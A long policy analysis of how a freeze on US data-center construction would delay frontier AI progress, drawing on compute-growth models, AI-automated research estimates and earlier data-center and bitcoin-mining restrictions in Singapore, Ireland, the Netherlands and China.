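The developer also reconstructed the 2039 result by hand. Surveys and interviews suggested that ten times the experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the model expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. Its contribution to yearly growth in research effort is therefore between

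$$2.5^{\log_{10}2} \approx 1.3 \quad \text{and} \quad 2.5^{\log_{10}3} \approx 1.55$$

The model gives labor less weight. A hundred times as much coding labor only doubles research effort, which the developer raised to three times to allow for other research staff. With labor growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, its contribution is a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. Taking 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labor, compute provides about 70% of the growth:

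$$\frac{\log 1.4}{\log 1.4 + \log 1.15} \approx 0.7$$

Without growth in experiment compute, research effort would grow at only 30% of its normal rate, and software progress would gradually slow toward 30% of its normal speed. The slowdown is gradual because the laboratory starts the freeze with as much compute as it would have had anyway, and falls behind only over time. Averaged over 12 years, software progress would run at about half its normal speed. Growth in training compute normally provides roughly half of all progress, and the freeze would remove that half too. Overall progress would therefore run at about a quarter of its normal speed, so three years of progress would take 12.

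A stop in 2029 would slow development much less because laboratories would already have most of the compute they needed. Automated coding would be about 1.2 years away at that point, and the stop would delay it by about a year.

Several of these inputs are now out of date because of later progress, and the default date of 2030 looks late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. If automated coding would otherwise arrive in 2028, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only a year or two before it, as the 2029 stop did in the original calculation. The delay could then be closer to one year than to nine.

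Compute is also growing faster than the calculation assumed, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. The faster compute is growing, the more a stop would slow model development. But the calculation probably gave too little weight to AI labor, which would make a stop less effective.

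### What an experiment needs

The best evidence that research can continue with little compute comes from past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cataloged 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations, and so would limiting their total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

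Some important discoveries took very little compute. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, which could be shown without a full training run. Testing them could still require many chips at once.

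Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A construction freeze would be far looser than any of these caps, since labs would keep hundreds of thousands of chips.

But the catalog leaves out most of the compute used in research. It counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced an idea, so it omits failed attempts, earlier work and many later tests at full scale. A laboratory doesn't know in advance which of its many small experiments will succeed. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need the capacity of around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress.

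Some ideas also show their value only in large training runs. Researchers at MIT FutureTech compared transformers with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Naively extending the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a factor of about 20,000. Although such a run would be more than a million times larger than those tested, the extrapolation shows how a researcher limited to small experiments could overlook a major discovery.

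Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms would improve models less if compute stopped growing, but expects the effect to be small. In his hypothetical example, a laboratory trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. At the old scale, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because laboratories probably measure progress over short periods, during which compute grows only severalfold.

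This argument is stronger for a short freeze than for a long one. A laboratory that missed one tripling of compute would lose a small part of the benefit of its new algorithms. After missing four, it would be training at 1/81 of its planned scale and might never find the methods that work best at the larger scale.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether more research labor can replace more experiment compute. Whitfill assumes in the main model that it can't, so algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Barnett's conclusion holds only if researchers can keep finding ideas with roughly the compute they have, by choosing experiments better and stopping bad ones sooner. Nobody has tested this by holding a leading laboratory's compute fixed while its research staff grew.

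### When AI does the research

AI agents now provide something close to that test because they have greatly increased the supply of research labor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on models, compute and staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

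The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for a freeze.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the assessment gives AI too much credit. When researchers become more productive, a laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

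$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} R^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $R$ is research compute. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If a freeze left a laboratory with 30% less research compute than it had planned, it would need 34% more labor to stay on schedule. The laboratory would once have had to hire a third more researchers, but the increase is modest when the labor comes from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa infers in a note for METR that coding agents alone more than double what each researcher achieves.

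The formula may overestimate research effort at the extremes, because it lets enough labor make up for any shortage of compute. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, adding coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed through extra labor shows that compute does not yet tightly limit research, but that it could later. A freeze would make that happen sooner.

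The largest disagreement is about what happens after AI can do all of the research. Davidson divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs and calls the result $r$. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows. If it is above 1, better AI produces research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, so a freeze that began after full automation would probably cause little delay. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who expects progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over algorithmic research.

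### How a laboratory would divide scarce compute

Final training runs are the easiest use of compute to protect. The 47-day frontier run described earlier needs 100,000 H100-class chips, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A run ten times as large would need a million chips for the same 47 days. A construction freeze therefore wouldn't stop a leading laboratory from training a much larger model, though the laboratory would have to suspend a lot of its other work.

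Most of the cuts would have to come from experiments or from paying users. Suppose a laboratory divides its compute as Anthropic did in 2025, with about 40% for users, and gets 80 units instead of a planned 100. Using Greenblatt's formula with labor unchanged, its options look like this:

| Choice | Units for users | Units for research | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40 | 60 | 100% |
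| Protect users | 40 | 40 | 83% |
| Cut both by a fifth | 32 | 48 | 90% |
| Protect research | 20 | 60 | 100% |

If every lab halved its service to users, token prices would rise, and at a demand elasticity of 1, revenue would stay the same. A lab that cut back alone would lose customers to its rivals. Labs that depend on revenue to pay for the compute they rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would find it harder than Google to protect research. High prices would also make each GPU-hour spent serving customers more valuable, which would give managers a reason to move chips away from research.

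AI-run research adds to demand for the same chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027 a leading company would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, about 20% each for training runs and outside users, and only 5–10% for running AI researchers. If that is roughly right, a laboratory short of compute could keep its AI researchers running but lack the chips to test their ideas. The forecast predates most current AI research tools. Better evidence may come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how the company allocates its compute and predicts that the numbers will shift if laboratories agree to slow down.

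Leading laboratories could also buy compute that others now use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The rest went to other companies' products, recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller developers. If the leading laboratories were willing to pay more for compute than these other users, a freeze would at first mainly affect the other users.

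### From a construction freeze to months of delay

The forecasts above mostly assume that laboratories get no additional compute. A freeze on American construction would be milder, because laboratories could still get newer chips, capacity abroad and a larger share of total compute.

Suppose that in the earlier worldwide example, where no construction moves abroad, three leading laboratories together start with 25% of the world's compute and plan to triple their compute each year. Without a freeze, their share would have to reach 36% after one year and 51% after two. If they reach the same shares of the smaller total under a freeze, their compute grows as follows.

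| Length of halt | No freeze | Chip replacement allowed | Chip replacement barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3× | 2.3× (3 months behind) | 1.9× (5 months behind) |
| Two years | 9× | 5.4× (6 months behind) | 4.0× (9 months behind) |

The delay in months is how far the laboratories' compute has fallen behind plan. In Whitfill's model, a lasting delay in compute delays capabilities by less at first, because research continues on the existing chips, and eventually by the same amount. Paying more for a larger share of the available compute or building data centers abroad would shorten the delay, while slow replacement of old chips would lengthen it.

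These figures are consistent with a guess by a critic of the Sanders bill, who said when Sanders announced it that even a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only months. The critic offered no calculation, but reasoned that existing data centers would keep running and companies would invest in better research and new power supplies. The AI Futures Model's delay of nine years is longer because it came from a permanent stop in the growth of laboratories' compute. A long freeze would become similar to that case once laboratories used most of the world's compute, because their own compute could then grow no faster than the total.

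A freeze on permits would begin to delay model development only around 2029. Laboratories might be adding compute more slowly by then, as OpenAI's projections suggest, so they would take longer to make up a shortfall. A laboratory that ends a year with 24% less compute than planned is three months behind if it triples its compute every year, but nearly five months behind if it only doubles it. The lost chips might matter less, however, if AI could do most AI research by 2029.

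### The compute overhang

Developers could make up some of the delay after a freeze ended. Researchers would have found better algorithms that they had not yet run at full scale, and companies might have chips in storage, finished data halls without servers, and power plants without customers. This unused potential is called a compute overhang. Critics of a pause worry that using it all at once would produce a sudden jump in capabilities, with little time to test the new models.

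The simplified version of Whitfill's model gives a rough idea of how much a freeze would slow development. The next table uses it to compare two ways of restarting after a laboratory's compute stops growing completely. It assumes that, before the freeze, training compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold.

| Length of stop | Behind at the end of the stop | If compute returns to its old path at once | If compute only resumes its old growth rate |
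|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 months | 2 months | 8 months, rising toward 12 |
| Two years | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months, rising toward 24 |

After a two-year stop, releasing all the withheld compute at once would multiply the laboratory's compute by 16 and deliver about a year's worth of ordinary progress immediately. A gradual restart would produce no such jump, so the laboratory would make up none of the delay. The delay would then grow, because the laboratory would have made some of the stop's discoveries soon afterwards anyway, with more compute.

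After a construction freeze ended, most of the missing computing capacity would probably return over several years rather than all at once. During the freeze, chip makers would have little reason to keep producing at full speed for buildings that didn't exist, and stored chips would lose value as newer ones appeared. New sites would also take a year or more to build.

After a freeze ended, compute would grow fastest in halls that were complete except for their servers. If the federal bill bars companies from installing racks, as its text suggests, a long freeze could leave many such halls, and operators could fill them within months if they had the chips. If the freeze also banned chip replacement for two years, operators could then nearly double the compute in their existing halls without building anything, as fast as new chips arrived. Allowing replacement during the freeze would weaken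 it but reduce the jump in compute at the end.

A law could limit the jump after a freeze by capping how much capacity companies may add each year. If compute had been growing fourfold a year before a one-year freeze, and the law then let it grow eightfold a year, it would take two years to return to its old path. The federal bill has no such cap, so construction could resume everywhere at once when its freeze ended.

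Governments or laboratories could also tie each step to safety instead of a fixed schedule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One proposed measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports developing shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. During a freeze, a laboratory could make much of its progress in that later stage without approaching a limit based on loss.

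## Earlier freezes on data centers in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Singapore, Ireland and the Amsterdam area restricted new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Capacity kept growing in all three, largely because projects that already had approval could go ahead. Singapore's rents became the highest in the world, and a large data center industry developed across the border in Malaysia, partly because of the pause.

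### Singapore's pause

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it would stop releasing State land for data centers and halt their development on existing State land because the sector was growing rapidly. The government had approved 14 data centers with 768 megawatts of IT power in five years, up from 12 with 307 megawatts in the previous five, according to the trade ministry's answer to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (MTI, 2021). Data centers used 5.3% of the country's electricity in 2019 and about 7% in 2020, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2021).

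Companies could still build sites that were already authorized, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Singapore's capacity therefore kept growing, though it is hard to say by how much. The trade ministry (MTI) counted about 1,000 megawatts of IT power in 2021 (*Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). By February 2026 the total exceeded 1,400 megawatts, according to the renamed communications ministry (MDDI, 2026), but that figure may include cooling. The property firm Knight Frank counts 1,118 megawatts of IT power in 2026, which would mean growth of only 12% in about five years.

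In July 2022 Singapore's government replaced the pause with a competition for small amounts of capacity. Each project needed 10 to 60 megawatts of IT power, and its total power could be at most 1.3 times its IT power, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore Tops APAC Data Centre Markets in 2022*. The government received more than 20 proposals. A year later it awarded about 80 megawatts to four of them, according to the Economic Development Board's (EDB) *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023). It awarded 200 megawatts in a second competition in August 2026 and will consider holding another in 18 to 24 months, according to EDB and IMDA's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026).

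Singapore has released 280 megawatts through these competitions in the four years since the pause formally ended, or about 70 a year, compared with about 154 a year approved before the pause. The new sites have also been slow to open. The operator DayOne planned to open the first phase of its 20-megawatt data center from the first competition in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. Including the three-year pause, builders have faced at least seven years of restricted supply.

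### What happened to rents

Most of the price evidence concerns colocation, in which a landlord rents out powered, cooled space and customers bring their own computers. By January 2022, less than 2% of Singapore's colocation space was vacant. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield said prices had risen since 2020 because of strong demand and supply "crippled" by the moratorium (Poh, 2022, *Singapore Tops 2022 Asia Pacific Data Centre Market Ranking, Places Second Globally*). In 2023 another property firm, CBRE, put Singapore's rents at $300–450 per kilowatt a month, the highest in the world. Tokyo's rents had stayed around $200, according to a separate CBRE release.

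In 2025 data center construction cost $14.53 per watt in Singapore, second only to Tokyo, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). Yet in early 2026 the average rent was $403 per kilowatt a month in Singapore and $280 in Tokyo, according to CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026). Construction costs therefore can't explain why rents are 44% higher in Singapore. Scarcity probably does, but Singapore was already short of land when the pause began in 2019, so the pause did not create all of the scarcity.

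The premium hasn't kept growing, either. Tokyo's rents have risen by about 40% since 2023, while Singapore's average is still within its 2023 range.

Landlords with existing buildings gained, as the theory of scarcity rent predicts. In 2024, Keppel DC REIT, an investment trust that owns eight data centers in Singapore and 17 elsewhere, renewed contracts at rents 39% higher. UOB Kay Hian's *Keppel DC REIT 2H24* (2025), a broker's note, attributes the increase to colocation leases in Singapore and tight vacancy there. In 2025 the increase on renewal was about 45%, according to Keppel DC REIT's *Second Half and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* (2026). These increases came years after the pause began, possibly because tenants had been paying rents fixed in older contracts. The AI boom probably contributed too.

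Owners of data center space did not all benefit equally. One of the trust's Singapore buildings was only 53% occupied at the end of 2025. CBRE notes that many of the city's older data centers were not designed for modern computing, so some vacant space may be of little use to customers who need more.

Even Singapore's rents add only modestly to the price of AI compute. A B200 that needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, would cost about $1.10 an hour to house at Singapore's average rent and 52 cents at Sydney's. The 59-cent difference is about 9% of the $6.62 an hour that a B200 rented for in December 2026. Large customers may pay less than these rents, which are for spaces of 250 to 500 kilowatts.

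### How much of Johor's growth came from the pause

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021, according to the property firm JLL. By 2024 it had 397 megawatts, nearly 80% of Malaysia's total. In Knight Frank's latest count, Johor has 1,110 megawatts, almost exactly as much as Singapore, and another 8,542 megawatts in the pipeline, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

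Everyone who has studied Johor's data center boom seems to think Singapore's pause contributed to it. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, concludes that the pause "helped boost" investment in Johor. But AMRO also lists the lowest electricity prices among Southeast Asia's five main economies, plentiful water, large tax allowances, and a neutral position between the United States and China. Johor can also use Singapore's undersea cables and draw on its technicians. All of these advantages would have attracted data centers without the pause.

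The Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, has had data centers since the 1990s and offers the same national tax incentives as Johor. In 2024 it had three times as many data centers as Johor but only 107 megawatts of capacity. Being next to Singapore clearly helped Johor, but this comparison can't show whether the reason was Singapore's pause or access to its cables and staff, because both favored Johor. The Klang Valley was also growing fast, with 378 megawatts on the way, so some of Johor's growth was part of a national boom.

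By a rough estimate, Singapore's pause could explain much of the data center capacity now running in Johor but little of the pipeline there. Three more years of approvals at the earlier rate of 154 megawatts a year would have added about 460 megawatts. If developers had built all of that in Johor instead, it would account for about 41% of the capacity there now. Counting the slow releases after 2022 as part of the freeze raises the missing approvals to about 800 megawatts, or 72% of Johor's current capacity. Even that is less than a tenth of the pipeline, which exceeds 8,500 megawatts.

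The calculation assumes that approvals in Singapore would have continued at their old pace. The AI boom would have increased demand for sites there, but Singapore has little land or spare power, and many of the new projects were too large for it. Companies leased 260 megawatts in Johor in the first half of 2025, 61% of it for social media platforms, according to Malay Mail (2025). That is nearly as much capacity as Singapore has released since 2022.

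Singapore's pause probably helped to start Johor's growth and may account for a large share of the data center capacity running there today. Cheap land, cheap power and rising demand seem to explain most of the capacity still to come. JLL no longer sees Johor as just a spillover market, according to TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*.

Two years into the pause, Johor had almost no data center capacity. Within about five more years, it had added enough to replace all the capacity that Singapore would have been expected to approve. The relocation rate was therefore probably low in the first few years, when sites already approved in Singapore covered part of the gap, but it could eventually have been close to 100%.

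By 2022 Malaysia and Indonesia were well ahead of Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines, where land ownership laws and telecoms rules held back construction, according to Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report 2023*. Building in the region continued during Singapore's pause, as reported in Asterisk, but being close to Singapore was not enough to attract it. Singapore is still the main location for services that can't tolerate delays, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*.

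Johor is now running into limits too. Only 0.7% of its colocation space is vacant. By December 2024, data centers had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts of power, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Johor rejected around 30% of applications over a five-month period that year. In February 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers for one or two years. Developers are looking at Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, where one company plans a 360-megawatt AI data center.

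### Efficiency as a condition of building

Singapore's pause is weak evidence that scarcity by itself makes companies more efficient. In 2024 a member of parliament asked which breakthroughs in cooling and efficiency the pause had produced. The government named none in its reply (MCI, 2024), but cited consultations held during the pause, conditions attached to the capacity released afterward, and new standards.

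Winners of Singapore's first competition committed to using liquid cooling, efficient computing equipment and designs that met the highest level of the country's green certification. The government says liquid cooling can cut a data center's energy use by more than 30% compared with air cooling. Winners of the second competition must also get at least half their power from sources such as low-carbon hydrogen, biomethane or solar panels on the building.

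Singapore introduced a standard in 2023 for running data centers in tropical climates at 26 degrees Celsius or more. Each extra degree saves 2–5% of cooling energy, according to Ashurst's *Lessons from Singapore Data Centres*. Raising the temperature from 22 to 26 degrees would save roughly 8–19% of cooling energy. If cooling used a quarter of a site's power, this would cut the site's total use by 2–5%.

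Rationing let the government demand more than an ordinary permit rule might, because more than 20 companies competed each time for a small amount of capacity. But the conditions cover only 280 megawatts, a fraction of Singapore's data center capacity, and don't apply to the projects that went to Johor. Malaysia has since issued its own efficiency guidelines, some of which companies must meet to get tax breaks. A bill introduced in Singapore in 2026 would set minimum standards for all its data centers, old and new, according to another MDDI (2026) reply. The government could have imposed those standards without a pause.

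Singapore's data centers were also fairly efficient before any of the new conditions. In 2021, their ratio of total power to IT power was about 5–10% better than that of others in the region.

### Ireland's limits on grid connections

Ireland restricted grid connections for data centers rather than their construction. By 2021 data centers were using 14% of the country's metered electricity, and the grid operator, EirGrid, was worried about supply, especially around Dublin. That November the energy regulator told grid companies to consider each applicant's location and whether it could provide its own power before offering a connection.

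According to the law firm Philip Lee, the regulator had rejected a formal moratorium because it would have conflicted with government policy. The responsible minister later told parliament that the decision "did not impose a moratorium" (Oireachtas, *Data Centres*, 2022). But another law firm, William Fry, wrote in *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* that the criteria were so strict that they had the effect of a moratorium.

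In 2021, The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development* reported that EirGrid had already agreed to connect about 1,800 megawatts of data centers and that applicants wanted another 2,000. Some in the industry feared that the new rules would stop even the agreed connections. But data centers' electricity use rose 91%, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Their share of national consumption reached 23%.

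The largest annual increase on record came in 2022, just after the restrictions began. Growth then slowed from 31% that year to about 10% in both 2024 and 2025. The restrictions may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth would also be expected to slow as the largest contracted sites filled up.

Ireland's data centers can still grow under the old contracts. They drew an average of about 875 megawatts in 2025, while EirGrid has contracts for about 2,000. According to the regulator, the CRU, EirGrid forecasts that demand under existing contracts will keep rising until 2034, when data centers would use 31% of Ireland's electricity. Growth can thus continue for more than a decade after a permit freeze if developers have secured enough capacity beforehand.

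The rules also encouraged developers to generate their own electricity. They favored "dispatchable" power, which an operator can turn on when demand requires it, so wind and solar alone did not qualify. Batteries could count, but a gas-fired plant was the obvious choice for a site that runs day and night. Such a plant may relieve the grid without reducing the data center's energy use or emissions.

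In December 2025 the regulator replaced the criteria with a clearer policy. A large data center must have generation or storage nearby that matches its maximum draw from the grid, with some adjustment for reliability. It must also get at least 80% of its annual electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, although developers have six years to get these running, according to RTÉ's *80% of data centre energy must come from renewables*. A 100-megawatt site that draws 80 megawatts on average would need an average of 64 megawatts from these projects, or about 210 megawatts of wind farms producing 30% of their maximum output.

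The new policy still leaves developers with almost no way to build around Dublin. Data centers there must bring generators, but the grid can't safely take more generators until EirGrid builds more high-voltage lines. When a power line has a fault, every nearby generator feeds current into it, and in parts of Dublin that current could already be close to or above what the grid's circuit breakers can interrupt. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) therefore describes the region as "fully constrained."

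Building elsewhere in Ireland is not much easier than building in Dublin. EirGrid thinks the areas around Galway, Limerick and Cork could take 150 to 300 megawatts in total, though probably not until the mid-2030s. Developers are interested in building another 6,000 megawatts. The Irish case suggests that relocation within a country can be low when the grid is short of capacity everywhere, even if developers are willing to leave the capital. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the blocked demand has gone to other countries.

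### The pause around Amsterdam

On July 11, 2019, the councils of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, voted to pause new data centers for a year. They used a Dutch planning tool that puts building permits on hold while a council prepares a new zoning plan. Haarlemmermeer's pause covered the whole municipality and also barred changes in the use of land or buildings, according to the official notice, Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019).

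The councils wanted more control over where data centers went. According to a 2020 study by the consultancies Buck Consultants International and CE Delft, applications were rising quickly and the region had very little electricity to spare for new sites. The Dutch Data Center Association, an industry group, said in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that the pause did not affect projects under way or pending permits, and that nearby towns such as Almere and Diemen remained open to new data centers.

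The pause ended in 2020, when Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer designated areas for data centers and limited their power. Amsterdam allowed 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) up to 2030 and Haarlemmermeer 750, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Amsterdam's data centre industry resumes activity*. Together, the two municipalities expected growth of about 137 megavolt-amperes a year. CBRE found that the Amsterdam market added 64 megawatts in the year to early 2026. The two measures of growth differ, but the comparison suggests that the municipal power limits were not the main constraint by then. CBRE attributes the slow growth to a shortage of grid power and a newer moratorium on projects above 70 megawatts.

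Accounts differ on how much the original pause affected investors. In Data Center Dynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*, the head of the local operator Switch Datacenters said the pause covered less than 20% of the market but gave Americans the impression that "Amsterdam is closed." But according to the official notice, the great majority of data centers and new applications were in the two municipalities it covered. Even if the pause covered a small part of the region, it probably covered most of the places where companies wanted to build.

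The later limits are aimed at very large sites. In North Holland, the province that includes Amsterdam, a 2022 strategy confined new data centers above a modest size to three municipalities, according to DLA Piper (2022). The national government then restricted new hyperscale data centers but exempted those that already existed or had permission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*. Old permissions have therefore become valuable. CBRE reports that one developer, Pure DC, got approval for new projects by reusing earlier approved proposals.

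Developers are now planning large campuses in Rotterdam and the north of the Netherlands. CBRE thinks some big customers may go abroad, where permits are easier to get.

Amsterdam did not run as short of data center space as Singapore. In early 2026, 9.4% of its space was vacant, the highest rate among Europe's four main markets, although it was also the slowest-growing of the four. Large AI customers may be leaving for places where they can get a whole campus, while smaller spaces stay empty. Customers can also go to London, Frankfurt or Paris, which have large data center industries, and a restriction raises local rents only if enough customers want to stay.

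### Outcomes compared

| Restriction | What could continue | Local result | Building elsewhere | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019–22: data centers on State land | Authorized projects | About 2% vacancy and very high rents | Johor grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW in 2026 | Competitions for 280 MW, with efficiency conditions |
| Ireland, from 2021: new grid connections, mainly around Dublin | Contracted sites | Data centers' electricity use up 91% from 2021 to 2025 | Little room in the west before the mid-2030s; moves abroad not measured | On-site power and renewable requirements; Dublin still constrained |
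| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, 2019–20: new data centers | Pending permits and sites in nearby towns | No clear lasting shortage of space | Nearby towns stayed open; relocation not measured | Designated areas and power limits to 2030 |
| Later Dutch limits: new hyperscale sites | Existing and permitted sites | Slow growth, but 9.4% vacancy in Amsterdam in 2026 | Large campuses planned in Rotterdam and the north | Still in force |

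The main limit of these comparisons is that the frozen markets were small. All of Singapore's data centers in 2021 had about as much IT power as Colossus 2 has today, and most of them did ordinary cloud computing. Freezing such a small part of a growing world market could not noticeably change the world price of compute or the pace of model development. These cases are much better evidence of how a freeze affects relocation and local rents.

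Even Singapore's rents may be a poor guide to the effects of a national freeze in the United States. If landlords in Singapore charge too much, customers can move to nearby Johor, which limits how far rents can rise. American landlords would face much less competition from abroad, especially if the federal bill's export ban worked, so rents could rise much further than they did in Singapore.

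## What limits on other energy-intensive industries did

Governments have restricted other power-hungry industries on a much larger scale than Singapore or Amsterdam restricted data centers. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, global mining capacity recovered in about six months, mostly in other countries. China's cap on aluminium smelting left the industry room to grow for years, and the big push to build smelters abroad came much later. American limits on factories and power plants show how hard it is to tell whether investment moved or was lost, and how long a restriction can last when it ends only once a condition is met.

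### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to compete at guessing a number. The first to guess it adds a block of transactions to bitcoin's shared record and receives new coins. The industry measures its total computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China had 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* notes that this share was already shrinking well before the government cracked down on mining in June 2021. After the crackdown, the world's hashrate fell 38% in a month. That was roughly China's remaining share, so Rauchs infers that Chinese miners all stopped at about the same time.

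Bitcoin's hashrate recovered quickly, from a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, to 194 EH/s by December 21, close to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In February 2022 it set a new record of 248 EH/s. The United States gained the most, and its increase from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022 made up about two-thirds of the net growth worldwide.

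Bitcoin's hashrate returned to its old level but remained below its earlier growth path. Year-end hashrate grew 47% in 2020, 18% in 2021 and 50% in 2022, based on weekly averages in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). If hashrate had grown as fast in 2021 as in 2020, it would have ended the year at about 210 EH/s instead of 168. By that measure, it was still 20% too low six months after the ban. The ban may not explain the whole gap, since the price of bitcoin and the supply of machines also affect growth.

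Some of the recovery also took place inside China. The table combines the Cambridge figures with June 2026 estimates from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which the mining services company Luxor publishes. The two series use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Share of world hashrate | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
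| China | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% | 2.6% |

China's reported hashrate of zero in August 2021 was probably wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and the pools locate miners by their internet connections. Reported Chinese hashrate rose from zero to 30 EH/s in September 2021, much faster than anybody could have built hidden sites. The Centre thinks many miners had kept operating behind foreign proxy servers and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. Proxy servers would also explain why Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizable mining industries when there was little sign of any.

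Underground Bitcoin miners in China survived by scattering small operations and using off-grid electricity. GulfBase (2025) carried a Reuters report that miners were again taking advantage of cheap power and a data center boom in some provinces. By mid-2026 China had about 115 EH/s of mining capacity, equal to four-fifths of the world total at the end of 2020, though newer machines do more work with the same electricity. A large AI company could not hide this way, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together.

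### Why miners could move so quickly

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining forced out existing machines, while a data center moratorium mostly stops new construction. A miner who lost a site in Sichuan could ship the machines to Texas and run them wherever there was spare power, but an AI company that loses a permit has to build a data center somewhere else before it can run its chips.

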